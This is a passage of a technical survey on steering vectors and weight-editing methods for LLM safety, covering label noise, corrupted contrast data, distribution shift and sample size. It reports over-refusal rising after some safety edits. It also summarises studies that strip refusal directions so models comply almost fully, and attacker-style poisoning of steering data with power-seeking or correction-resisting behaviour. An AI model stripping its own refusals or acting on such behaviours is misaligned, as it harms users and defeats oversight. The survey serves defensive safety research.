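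Other details of UWM can change the ranking itself. For the text encoder, D'Incà and colleagues multiply the ratio by the size of the weight. A weight of size 0.5 with a ratio of 3 scores 1.5 and ranks above a weight of size 1 with a ratio of 1.2. At e = 0.2 their scores become 0.93 and 1.12, so the order reverses. UWM also divides each score by the standard deviation of the activation within the class, and this standard deviation changes when the classes mix. Suppose one weight has a ratio of 3 because its input is larger on unsafe examples, and another has a ratio of 3.1 only because its input varies less on them. At e = 0.2 these ratios become 1.86 and 1.70, so the order again reverses.

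Subtracting the safe score from the unsafe one would avoid most of these problems. If the standard deviations stay the same, every difference is multiplied by 1 − 2e, just as the difference of means is, so even a cumulative threshold selects the same weights. But this score doesn't find the right weights, so its tolerance of wrong labels is of little use. When D'Incà and colleagues tried it for other reasons, adaptive selection raised CLIP's group safety score only from 1.2% to 1.3%, compared with 4.5% for the ratio. In their supplement, adaptive selection on the unsafe score alone gave 3.4%, so dividing by the safe score added 1.1 points.

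### Why ProFS can ignore which sentence is toxic

Each row tᵢ of the table T in ProFS is the difference between a toxic sentence and its non-toxic counterpart, so swapping the two turns tᵢ into −tᵢ. The singular vectors that ProFS uses are the eigenvectors of

TᵀT = Σ tᵢtᵢᵀ

and (−tᵢ)(−tᵢ)ᵀ = tᵢtᵢᵀ, because the two minus signs cancel. Swapping any number of pairs therefore leaves the directions unchanged.

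A four-row example shows how ProFS differs from steering with a difference of means. Suppose the rows are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and the leading singular vector also points along the first axis. If an annotator swaps the labels in the first two pairs, their rows become (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). The average is now (0, 0), so the steering vector would be zero, but the leading singular vector still points along the first axis. Steering depends on which direction along that axis is toxic, while ProFS removes the whole axis.

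Uppaal and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 500 pairs and compared ProFS with DPO on the same pairs. The unedited model's toxicity was 48.0%.

| Share of pairs swapped | Toxicity after ProFS | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | 37.6% |
| 10% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| 30% | 26.8% | 45.8% |
| 40% | 27.3% | 48.0% |
| 50% | 28.2% | 51.4% |

DPO stopped helping when 40% of the pairs were swapped and made the model more toxic at 50%. ProFS's results changed by less than the usual variation between runs, and the model's perplexity stayed between 32.0 and 32.5. Swapping half the pairs is the hardest version of this test for ProFS, because swapping all of them reverses every row and gives the original result.

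The invariance is exact only if the table stays fixed. Before the decomposition, ProFS removes the direction μ, the average activation of the sentences labelled non-toxic. Swapped pairs put toxic sentences into that average, which changes μ and so slightly changes the table. Uppaal and colleagues' proof doesn't account for this, but the effect should be small, because they found that the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction in GPT-2.

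When half the pairs are in the wrong order, the labels contain no information about which sentence is toxic. ProFS still works because somebody chose pairs that differ mainly in toxicity, so its information about what is unsafe comes from that choice. The proof doesn't cover errors in choosing pairs, so pairs that differ strongly in length or style can still lead to a wrong edit, even if the team labels them carefully.

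*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. The vector was meant to capture the reasoning involved in judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the model made most of its mistakes on one class of answer, so the contrast also captured a preference for one answer over the other. Using the first principal component, which is closely related to ProFS's leading singular vector, led to the same failure and reduced accuracy on entailment cases to 44.2%.

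The swap test also leaves out a kind of error found in the ProFS data. Neither sentence in the pair about netball associations is toxic, so in either order its row contains only noise and differences in subject matter. Such rows do no harm while toxicity remains the strongest difference across the table, and Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that it did. With many more of these rows, ordinary subjects would move up the ranking.

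### Errors concentrated on one kind of harm

Annotators are unlikely to make mistakes at the same rate on every kind of request. The technical term is instance-dependent corruption, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a formal account in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. For a difference of means, it is enough to follow each kind of harm separately. Let kind *k* make up a share w_k of the harmful requests, let d_k be the difference between its average activation and the harmless average, and let e_k be the share of its labels that are wrong. If enough harmless requests also have wrong labels to keep the classes equal in size, then

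v̂ = Σ w_k(1 − 2e_k)d_k

Each kind of harm now has its own factor. If annotators label one kind at chance, its factor is zero, and the vector has the same direction as if the team had never collected examples of that harm. If they get most of its labels wrong, the factor is negative, and steering pushes the model the wrong way on that harm.

The invented contrast set of ten harmful requests (eight about weapons, two about fraud) and ten harmless ones shows how few errors this takes. Weight A responds to weapons and weight B to fraud. Suppose an annotator swaps the labels of one fraud request and one harmless request, or of both fraud requests and two harmless ones.

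| Fraud requests labelled harmless | Ratio of Wanda scores (A, B) | Difference of means (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72, 2.00 | (1.6, 0.6) |
| One of two | 2.72, 1.00 | (1.6, 0) |
| Both | 2.72, 0.50 | (1.6, −0.6) |

With one fraud request on each side, only two of the 20 labels are wrong, but weight B has a ratio of exactly 1, the same as if the contrast set contained no fraud. With both fraud requests on the wrong side, weight B looks important for safe requests, so a method based on ratios would protect it. The results for weapons don't change, so a test made up mostly of weapons requests would not reveal the problem.

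Real labels have uneven error rates. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that people who relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, kept 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. (These are evidently shares of all the prompts, since they add up to 100%.) Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful purpose behind an innocent framing (18.7%, compared with 7.0% for other prompts).

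If every label change corrected a random error and the classes were balanced, a difference of means computed from the original labels would be 45% as long as it should be. Some of the changes probably reflect differences of opinion, so the true loss may be smaller. But the difference of means would shrink more for disguised harm than for obvious harm, so the edit would be weakest against requests written to get around it. Bodin and colleagues got their most effective vector for Tülu from WildGuardMix, but they sorted its examples by recorded refusals, so errors in the harm labels would have had little effect.

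Labelling a model's answer with the label of its prompt can produce even more one-sided errors. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared prompt labels with judgements of the whole exchange on 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The two matched in only 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the judge, and most mismatches were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious. Harmful responses were rare, averaging 5.55% in the worst of the model families tested.

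A team that treats every answer to a malicious prompt as harmful will therefore put many safe answers in its "harmful" class, and many of these are presumably refusals. They aren't a random selection of safe answers, so the shrinkage formula doesn't apply. The vector would partly describe how a refusal differs from an ordinary answer, and removing it to reduce harm could make the model less likely to refuse. This consequence is inferred from the labels and is not a measured result.

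### When the label is ambiguous

If informed people disagree about a request, no single label is simply wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* allows for this, since its clean labels can themselves be uncertain and it reserves "noise" for errors added on top. The difference between the two matters to a team's decisions, but it disappears in the calculation. If pᵢ is the share of people who call request i unsafe, hᵢ is its activation and the "safe" and "unsafe" votes are equal in number across N requests, the vector that keeps every vote simplifies to

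v̂ = (2/N) Σ (2pᵢ − 1)hᵢ

A request that all annotators call unsafe has a weight of 1, while one that divides them 60 to 40 has a weight of 0.2. An obviously dangerous request that careless annotators mislabel 40% of the time also has a weight of 0.2. That weight is appropriate for the disputed request but too low for the dangerous one, so a team has to find out why its annotators disagreed before it can interpret a weak edit.

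Labeling each request with one randomly chosen person's vote gives nearly the same vector on average, but with more sampling error. Labels can also be graded from the start. In *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a judge model scores the model's answers to each prompt from −1 (compliance) to 1 (refusal), and these scores determine the prompt's weight in its class average.

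### What happens when researchers corrupt the data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors on deliberately damaged data. They used three models with 3 to 7 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction. For each behaviour they had 1,000 pairs of responses, one with the behaviour and one without, and used 800 to compute a difference of means and 200 to test it. They measured how much steering raised the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour relative to its score for the other answer.

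The steering strength was chosen with clean data and then kept fixed, so any shortening of the steering vector would weaken the steering. Up to 40% of the pairs were then corrupted in three ways. Random corruption replaced both responses with strings of random characters. Mislabelling swapped the two responses in a pair. Coordinated corruption replaced the pairs with ones for another behaviour, as an attacker might do.

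Simple algebra predicts the effect of each labelling problem. Suppose correctly labelled pairs give a vector v of length 1. If a share *q* of the pairs is random text, those pairs add almost nothing to the difference, so the length falls to 1 − q. Swapping the labels on the same share gives 1 − 2q. If that share instead comes from another behaviour with vector w, the result is (1 − q)v + qw, which changes the angle as well. The table applies these formulas to behaviours whose vectors have equal length and a cosine of −0.67, the value Anderson and colleagues report for coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction. The table's figures are calculations, not their measurements.

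| Share corrupted | Length with random text | Length with swapped pairs | Length along the intended direction, coordinated | Change in angle, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 5° |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 13° |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 24° |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 42° |

Anderson and colleagues measured the vector's length and angle on the Llama model, and their results follow this pattern. Random text hardly changed the angle and shortened the vector somewhat. Swapped pairs left the angle almost unchanged but shortened the vector much more, and steering became noticeably worse once more than 20% of pairs were swapped. The researchers point out that a team that tunes the steering strength would be almost unaffected by this. Coordinated corruption turned the vector towards the other behaviour, which no change of strength can correct.

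Steering tolerated every kind of corruption up to about 10% to 20% of the pairs. This is encouraging for teams with ordinary labelling errors, though none of the six behaviours is refusal of harmful requests. The figure also describes errors spread at random over one behaviour, so it does not cover a set in which a single kind of harm makes up 10% of the pairs and has all its labels wrong. Relabelling WildGuardMix changed 27.5% of its labels, which is more than the 10% to 20% that steering tolerated.

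Coordinated corruption can also be hard to notice, because it often made the model show more of the injected behaviour while the intended steering still worked reasonably well. In some tests on the Mistral and OLMo models, though, the injected behaviour didn't increase. When the two behaviours were closely related, such as seeking power and seeking wealth, the injected pairs sometimes even improved the intended steering. A 100-question test of general knowledge showed only small effects, so it wouldn't have revealed the corruption. Using about 8,000 training pairs instead of 800 made the results vary less between runs, but corruption did about as much damage.

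### Averages that resist outliers

A robust mean is an average that a minority of bad data points can't move very far. Anderson and colleagues tried several and had the most success with one devised by Lee and Valiant. Roughly, it uses the ordinary average to locate the centre of the data, gives points outside a central region less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. They applied it to each class separately, then subtracted one mean from the other as usual.

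When random text corrupted the data, the Lee-Valiant mean steered as well as a mean from clean data until corruption exceeded 30%. With swapped pairs, it recovered much of the lost length and steered nearly as well as with clean data, except at 40% corruption. It also removed most of the effect of injected pairs when the directions for the two behaviours were roughly opposite.

The robust mean was less reliable when the unwanted examples showed a behaviour similar to the intended one, because the activations overlap and the unwanted examples no longer stand out. When Anderson and colleagues added power-seeking pairs to data on wealth-seeking, the robust mean gave less weight to some genuine wealth-seeking examples and turned the vector further towards power-seeking than the ordinary mean did.

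The other robust methods did worse, and most gave almost the same vector as the ordinary mean. Some are designed to delete outliers but found none. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the activations don't have the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and that 800 examples are too few for activations with thousands of dimensions. But the larger dataset didn't solve the problem, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Taking the difference within each pair before computing the robust mean usually made the results worse.

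In a safety edit, a robust mean may also treat a rare kind of harm as corruption, because both can appear as a small group of points far from the average. The experiments didn't test this risk. In the example with eight weapons requests and two fraud requests, halving the weight of the fraud requests would reduce the fraud part of the difference of means from 0.6 to 0.33, even though every label is correct. A team with enough examples of each kind of harm could avoid this by computing a robust mean for each kind and combining the means in the proportions it wants.

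## When the inputs in use differ from the examples

A team that computes a separate mean for each kind of harm must choose how much weight to give each one when combining them. The obvious choice is to match the mix of requests that users will send, but public datasets seldom have that mix. A contrast set can therefore cover every kind of harm, with every label correct, and still produce an edit that suits the dataset better than it suits users' requests.

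### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a request and y its label, "safe" or "unsafe". Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

p_sample(x) ≠ p_use(x)

p_sample(y | x) = p_use(y | x)

In covariate shift, some requests are more or less common in use than in the sample, but the right label for any given request stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input. In target shift, the share of each class changes but the mix of requests within each class doesn't. In concept shift, the right label for a request changes.

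| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each request occurs | The right label for each request | Fraud is more common among users' requests than in the dataset |
| Target shift | The share of requests that are unsafe | The mix of requests within each class | Half the examples are unsafe, but only one user request in a hundred is |
| Concept shift | The right label for some requests | Possibly everything else | A new policy permits questions about picking locks |

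Target shift, where only the proportion of harmful requests changes, doesn't affect a difference of means or a ratio of average scores, because both methods average each class separately. But it does affect how many of the edited model's refusals are justified. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its refusals are justified. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, the model refuses an average of 0.95 harmful and 4.95 harmless requests per hundred, so only 16% of its refusals are justified. A team that tuned the edit's strength on a balanced set might prefer a weaker edit for real traffic.

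Concept shift calls for new labels, because changing how much each example counts can't move a request from one class to the other. Covariate shift can change the mix of requests within a class, and therefore the class averages. In principle, a team can correct for that by reweighting its existing examples, without relabelling them or collecting more.

### Weighting examples by how often they occur in use

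The standard correction comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Each example gets a weight equal to its density in use divided by its density in the sample:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_sample(x)

If each request x in the sample has weight w(x) = p_use(x) / p_sample(x), the weighted average over the sample estimates the plain average over the requests in use. For a difference of means, an engineer would compute the weights within each class, safe and unsafe, and replace each class average with Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where hᵢ is the activation that request i produces.

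Survey researchers do the same thing when they post-stratify. As Sarig and colleagues explain, they sort the respondents into categories after the survey and weight each category to match its share of the population. If category k makes up a share P_k of the population and supplies n_k of the n respondents, each of those respondents gets the weight

w_k = P_k / (n_k / n)

For categories, a density is a share, so the two formulas are identical. Shimodaira also makes the connection to sample surveys. PAIR uses the same ratio to weight groups of annotators instead of requests.

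Suppose a team has 128 unsafe prompts, 120 of kind A and 8 of kind B, but the two kinds are equally common in use. Each A prompt gets a weight of 0.5 / (120/128) ≈ 0.53, and each B prompt gets 0.5 / (8/128) = 8. Each kind then has a total weight of 64.

The price is precision, because half of the average now rests on eight prompts. Survey researchers measure this loss with Kish's effective sample size:

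n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 128² / (120 × 0.533² + 8 × 8²) ≈ 30

If activations vary equally within the two kinds, the weighted average of 128 prompts is as precise as a plain average of 15 A and 15 B prompts. Writing 22 more B prompts would raise the effective size from 30 to 96, so a team that can write new examples will usually gain more from doing so than from weighting the ones it has.

As a compromise, Kimura and Hino describe a method that raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which introduces some bias but improves stability. The table uses the invented activations from the discussion of sampling frames, with safe requests at (0, 0), kind A at (4, 0) and kind B at (0, 4). An engineer subtracts the vector from the activations of harmful requests to bring them closer to those of safe requests.

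| Weights | Share of B in the average | Vector | Distance of A from safe requests | Distance of B from safe requests | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | (3.75, 0.25) | 0.35 | 5.30 | 128 |
| Square roots (λ = 0.5) | 21% | (3.18, 0.82) | 1.16 | 4.50 | 95 |
| Full (λ = 1) | 50% | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 30 |

Without weights, the edit nearly solves A but moves B farther from the safe requests than its starting distance of 4 units. Full weights give the smallest average squared distance for the mix in use, but make A worse. These formulas are well established for surveys and for models that learn by training. Applying them to a training-free safety edit is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it.

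### What weights can't repair

If the sample contained no B prompts, the formula for B's weight would divide by zero. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey that is meant to represent North America but includes only people in the United States. No weights will make that sample represent Canadians, however much the researchers know about their respondents. Importance weighting therefore can't help with harms that are absent from the source.

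The second limit is that a team has to know the density ratio. The direct approach is to estimate the two densities and divide one by the other, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* notes that this tends to work poorly because densities are hard to estimate. Other methods estimate the ratio without estimating each density separately. Teams need the weights most when the two distributions are far apart, but even these methods become much less accurate in that case, according to Kimura and Hino.

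Activations make the problem harder because they have so many dimensions. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of weighted estimates can rise sharply with the number of dimensions. Suppose, for example, that every number in an activation varies independently, with a bell-shaped distribution, and that the requests in use shift each number's average by a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if the engineer knew the density ratio exactly, n examples would give an effective sample size of about n·e^(−0.01d), where d is the number of dimensions. For 128 examples, that is about 47 with 100 dimensions and about 2 with 400. A typical language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. These are correlated, which softens the effect, but a few hundred examples are still very few for this purpose.

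Weighting by a few categories that people can name, such as the kind of harm, the language and the format of the request, is more practical. A team could estimate each category's share from a sample of its users' requests. If it knows the share of each language and the share of each harm but not how they combine, it can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match each set of shares in turn until the weights stop changing. Both methods assume that the examples within a category resemble the requests in use. If a dataset's fraud requests are blunt commands and users' fraud requests are polite stories, giving the dataset's requests more weight won't correct the difference.

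### Why the best edit depends on the mix

Some models need no weights, however different the inputs are. Shimodaira showed that if a model's form is correct, meaning that some setting of its parameters describes the true relation between inputs and labels, the ordinary unweighted estimate is the best choice in large samples. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof. Let p* be the true distribution of labels and p_θ the one that a model with parameters θ predicts. For any input x,

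E[log p*(Y | x)] − E[log p_θ(Y | x)] = KL(p* ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0

where the expectation is over the true labels for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. The true parameters therefore do at least as well as any others at every single input, and so on average over any mix of inputs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that in this situation the unweighted estimate also needs fewer examples than the weighted one.

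When a model has the wrong form, its best fit depends on the inputs. If the true relation is y = x², the best straight line has a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. A quadratic model fits both ranges, so the examples need no weights. Shimodaira proved that when the model is wrong, the density ratio is the best weight for a large sample, while the best choice for a moderate sample lies between full weights and none.

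A steering vector is like the straight line. In the two-harm example, the ideal edit would subtract (4, 0) from requests of kind A and (0, 4) from requests of kind B, which would be right for any mix of the two. A single vector can only subtract the average of these, which changes with the proportions of A and B. Removing both directions, as ProFS can, would also be right for any mix.

A mask, the list of weights that an edit changes, is also a summary, and it can change abruptly as the mix of requests shifts. In the earlier example with a weapons weight and a fraud weight, the ratio of Wanda scores selects the weapons weight if requests about weapons make up more than about 65% of the harmful ones, and the fraud weight otherwise. A team would edit the wrong weight if 80% of its harmful examples were about weapons but its users' harmful requests were split evenly between weapons and fraud.

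### New prompts, formats and tasks

Researchers have mostly studied distribution shift by computing a steering vector on one kind of prompt and applying it to another. In an early test, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) computed steering vectors as differences of means from multiple-choice questions on 40 behaviours, using Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, both now old models. They then added instructions to the prompts to encourage or discourage the behaviour. They measured steerability as the slope of the line relating the vector's strength to the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour.

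Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually worked on the altered ones (rank correlation 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen), but the effect was weaker on average. They also tended to transfer better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly, although this relation was weak. This is unfortunate for safety work, because an edit is usually meant to change what a model does where it behaves badly.

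Steering was sometimes unreliable even without a shift in the inputs. For several behaviours, it had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the new questions of the original kind. It also worked better when the desired answer was labelled with a particular letter, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the examples. A poor result on a different kind of input is therefore evidence of a failure caused by shift only if the vector worked on the original kind.

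Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the format of the examples. They put the same questions in seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, sample answers or a completed answer, and tested all the vectors on one format. With a few hundred examples, drawing a different sample barely changed a vector's direction (cosine above 0.99), but changing the format gave cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 (angles of roughly 31 to 86 degrees). The vectors still worked about equally well on average, and each steered the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. This fits the idea that a vector summarizes those differences, because an average represents them best when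 they are alike.

Both experiments used multiple-choice tests, whereas users mostly read free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) took vectors chosen on multiple-choice questions and applied them to open-ended answers. Steering still worked in both directions for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Steering against refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A team that had checked its refusal vector only on multiple-choice questions could have deployed an edit that slightly reduced refusal when it was meant to increase it.

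The task can matter as well as the format. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, such as how to make good coffee, and used them to steer summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, while the tweet style became stronger. They note that the results depend on the judge model as well as the task, so some of the change may come from the scoring. The study tested writing styles, and a refusal vector might transfer better or worse.

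Fine-tuning results suggest, by analogy, what a better-matched contrast set might achieve. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, split 2,134 harmful requests into a harmful core, such as "chemical warfare agents", and a style, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the request included the style. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests for lists made it more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists, and the same happened with poems. Adding a small number of safety examples in the same styles as the rest of the training data protected the models better than five other defences did. This matching resembles post-stratification, except that it changes the sample itself instead of weighting it. The analogy is limited because ordinary training can learn a different response to each style, while a single vector has to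 average over them.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Refusal directions transfer well between languages in which a model already refuses. Earlier work found that removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts largely stopped refusals in every language tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the test with English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in all four languages, and removing the Belarusian direction raised it to 90–97%. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had no measurable effect in any language, including its own.

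This is probably because the model seldom refused in Bashkir or Tajik to begin with, so its activations in those languages contained only a weak or noisy trace of refusal. A team with mostly Bashkir-speaking users might therefore get a better direction from English examples than from Bashkir ones. Matching the examples to the inputs in use is the right aim only if the model already represents the wanted distinction in those inputs. The experiment removed refusal, though, so it doesn't show that adding the English direction would make the model refuse harmful requests in Bashkir.

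The type of model also limits where a direction works. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied a model that writes by filling in masked words. A direction that suppressed its refusals transferred between English and Chinese but had no effect on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model that predicts the next word.

Most contrast sets consist of single requests, but many users hold long conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns, with every setting tuned on the first turn. Steering with a difference of means made the model repeat itself, and the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10%. With the paper's own subspace method, the share fell from 93% to 80%, mostly because replies became less fluent, though they stayed on the concept. With a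 written instruction, it fell from 91% to 71%.

*DIAL* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline for a small add-on trained only on single replies. Its score for expressing a concept fell from 1.13 on the second turn to 0.69 on the tenth, still well above the model's 0.16 without steering. Neither experiment concerns refusal, and both add something to the activations at run time. An edit to the weights also acts on every word of a conversation, so its effect may last equally well, but neither experiment tested this.

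### One direction for many models

The model can change after the edit as well as the inputs. Many organisations download models that somebody else has fine-tuned, which often weakens their safety training. Recomputing an edit for each one would take time, so Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compute a direction once, from the original instruction-trained model, and apply it to that model's relatives. The contrast set combines nine collections of harmful prompts with five of harmless ones. The edit is

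W_new = W + λ·v(vᵀW)

where v is the difference of means, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes into the residual stream. The term vᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, so the edit multiplies that part by 1 + λ. (With λ = −1 it would remove the direction, as ProFS does.) In the main version, each layer has its own direction, and λ is 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones.

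Han and Takahashi tested the edit on 15 benchmarks. The table gives the average change in percentage points, and a positive number is an improvement in every column.

| Original model | Relatives tested | Safety | Cybersecurity misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
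| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Safety and over-refusal both increased in all four families. The relatives of Qwen3.5-27B refused 59% of the harmless test requests, many of which look suspicious, before the edit and 67% after it. A cruder version of the edit, with one direction for every layer and λ = 1, improved the Qwen3-1.7B family's cybersecurity score by 26.8 points but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 74% to 95%.

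The averages also hide failures, as three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B relatives did worse overall after the edit. How close a model's own refusal direction was to the original didn't predict how much the model gained. One model whose direction had moved a long way gained 6.5 points overall, while another whose direction had barely moved gained 0.1.

The smaller gains are uncertain because the three judge models that scored the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. With a single judge, the average safety gain on the small models could become a loss. Han and Takahashi also note that their test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the examples used to compute the direction. The results are therefore evidence that a direction can transfer between related models, but not that it works on new kinds of requests.

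In a further experiment, Han and Takahashi replaced the harmless examples, which included many near misses, with ordinary Alpaca instructions and tested the resulting direction on two models that had done badly. With the original examples, the edit had lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 4.8 points on one model and 4.2 on the other. With the Alpaca instructions, it raised acceptance by 1.2 and 4.5 points, though the second model's safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if near misses made better harmless examples. The two models may have improved partly because Han and Takahashi picked them for their poor first results, so the experiment needs repeating on all the models. Still, the harmful examples, the strength of the edit and the models stayed the same, so the choice of harmless examples alone turned an increase in over-refusal into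 a decrease.

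## How many examples are enough, and which tests expose a biased set

Over-refusal fell instead of rising when Han and Takahashi took their harmless examples from a different collection. Drawing more examples from the original collections would probably not have had this effect, because a larger sample only brings an estimate closer to the average of its source. A team deciding how many examples it needs also has to consider how far that average is from the one it wants.

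### Bias and variance

Let v be the difference of means over the target population, v_s the one that an unlimited sample from the team's source would give, and v̂ the estimate from n harmful examples. If the team knows the harmless average exactly, the expected squared error is

E‖v̂ − v‖² = ‖v_s − v‖² + τ²/n

The first term is the squared bias. In the second term, τ² is the variance of a single example's activation, summed over all dimensions. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

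In the earlier invented example with two harms, harm A averages (4, 0) and makes up 70% of harmful requests, harm B averages (0, 4) and makes up 30%, and the correct vector is (2.8, 1.2). A source with only harm A has a squared bias of 1.2² + 1.2² = 2.88. If activations vary around the average for their own harm with a total variance of 28.8, the variance in a source with both harms is 35.52, because the distance between the two averages adds 6.72.

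| Harmful examples | Squared error, source with only harm A | Squared error, source with both harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.76 | 3.55 |
| 100 | 3.17 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.91 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 2.88 | 0 |

Thirteen examples from the complete source give a smaller expected error than any number from the narrow one.

The variance term behaves much as the formula predicts in real models. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. They proved that the variance of these directions falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed it in experiments on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. Their proof keeps the concept examples fixed, so it covers only the variance that comes from the random examples. Similarly, if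 a team has 128 harmful prompts, adding harmless ones will not reduce the variance of the harmful average, which stays at τ²/128.

Scores that depend on a cutoff may not stabilize in the same way. For example, researchers measure how much a classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras by calculating the share of zebra pictures for which moving along the stripes direction raises the zebra score. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of this share stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this mainly to pictures on which the effect is close to the cutoff of zero, since a tiny change in the direction can flip its sign. They recommend one large sample for a stable direction, but an average over several smaller runs for a stable share. A list of selected weights also depends on a cutoff, so weights near it may keep entering and leaving the list even when samples are large.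 Nobody seems to have tested this on a safety edit.

### When a huge sample is worth very little

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample average as a product of three quantities:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the value in the population. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. In a simple random sample from a population of N, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), which is practically zero for a large population.

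Even a tiny correlation between being sampled and the answer given can greatly reduce the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same squared error. *Missing data as data* gives this size as roughly f/[(1 − f)ρ²], where f is the fraction of the population sampled and ρ is the correlation. In surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng warns that more data of this kind makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

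*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes a similar case in India. Estimates of vaccine uptake were off by an average of 37% in a survey of Facebook users with a median of 25,000 responses, and by an average of 14% in a designed survey of about 2,700 people.

The formula also applies to one number in an activation. Suppose the target population is a million requests and a team has 128 of them. If the team drew them at random, ρ would typically be about 0.001 in size and the effective sample size would be 128. If ρ were 0.005, the effective sample size would be about five.

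In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object that the formula ignores measurement error. Their group ran the American version of the Facebook survey, which other researchers had criticised using Meng's method. They imagine a population in which half the people are vaccinated. In one case, researchers draw a perfect random sample, but an intimidating interviewer makes everyone claim to be vaccinated, so the calculated ρ is large. In the other case, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question. The estimate of 50% is correct and the calculated ρ is close to zero, despite the extreme selection. Wrong labels in a contrast set could likewise hide a bad mix of requests or make a good mix look bad.

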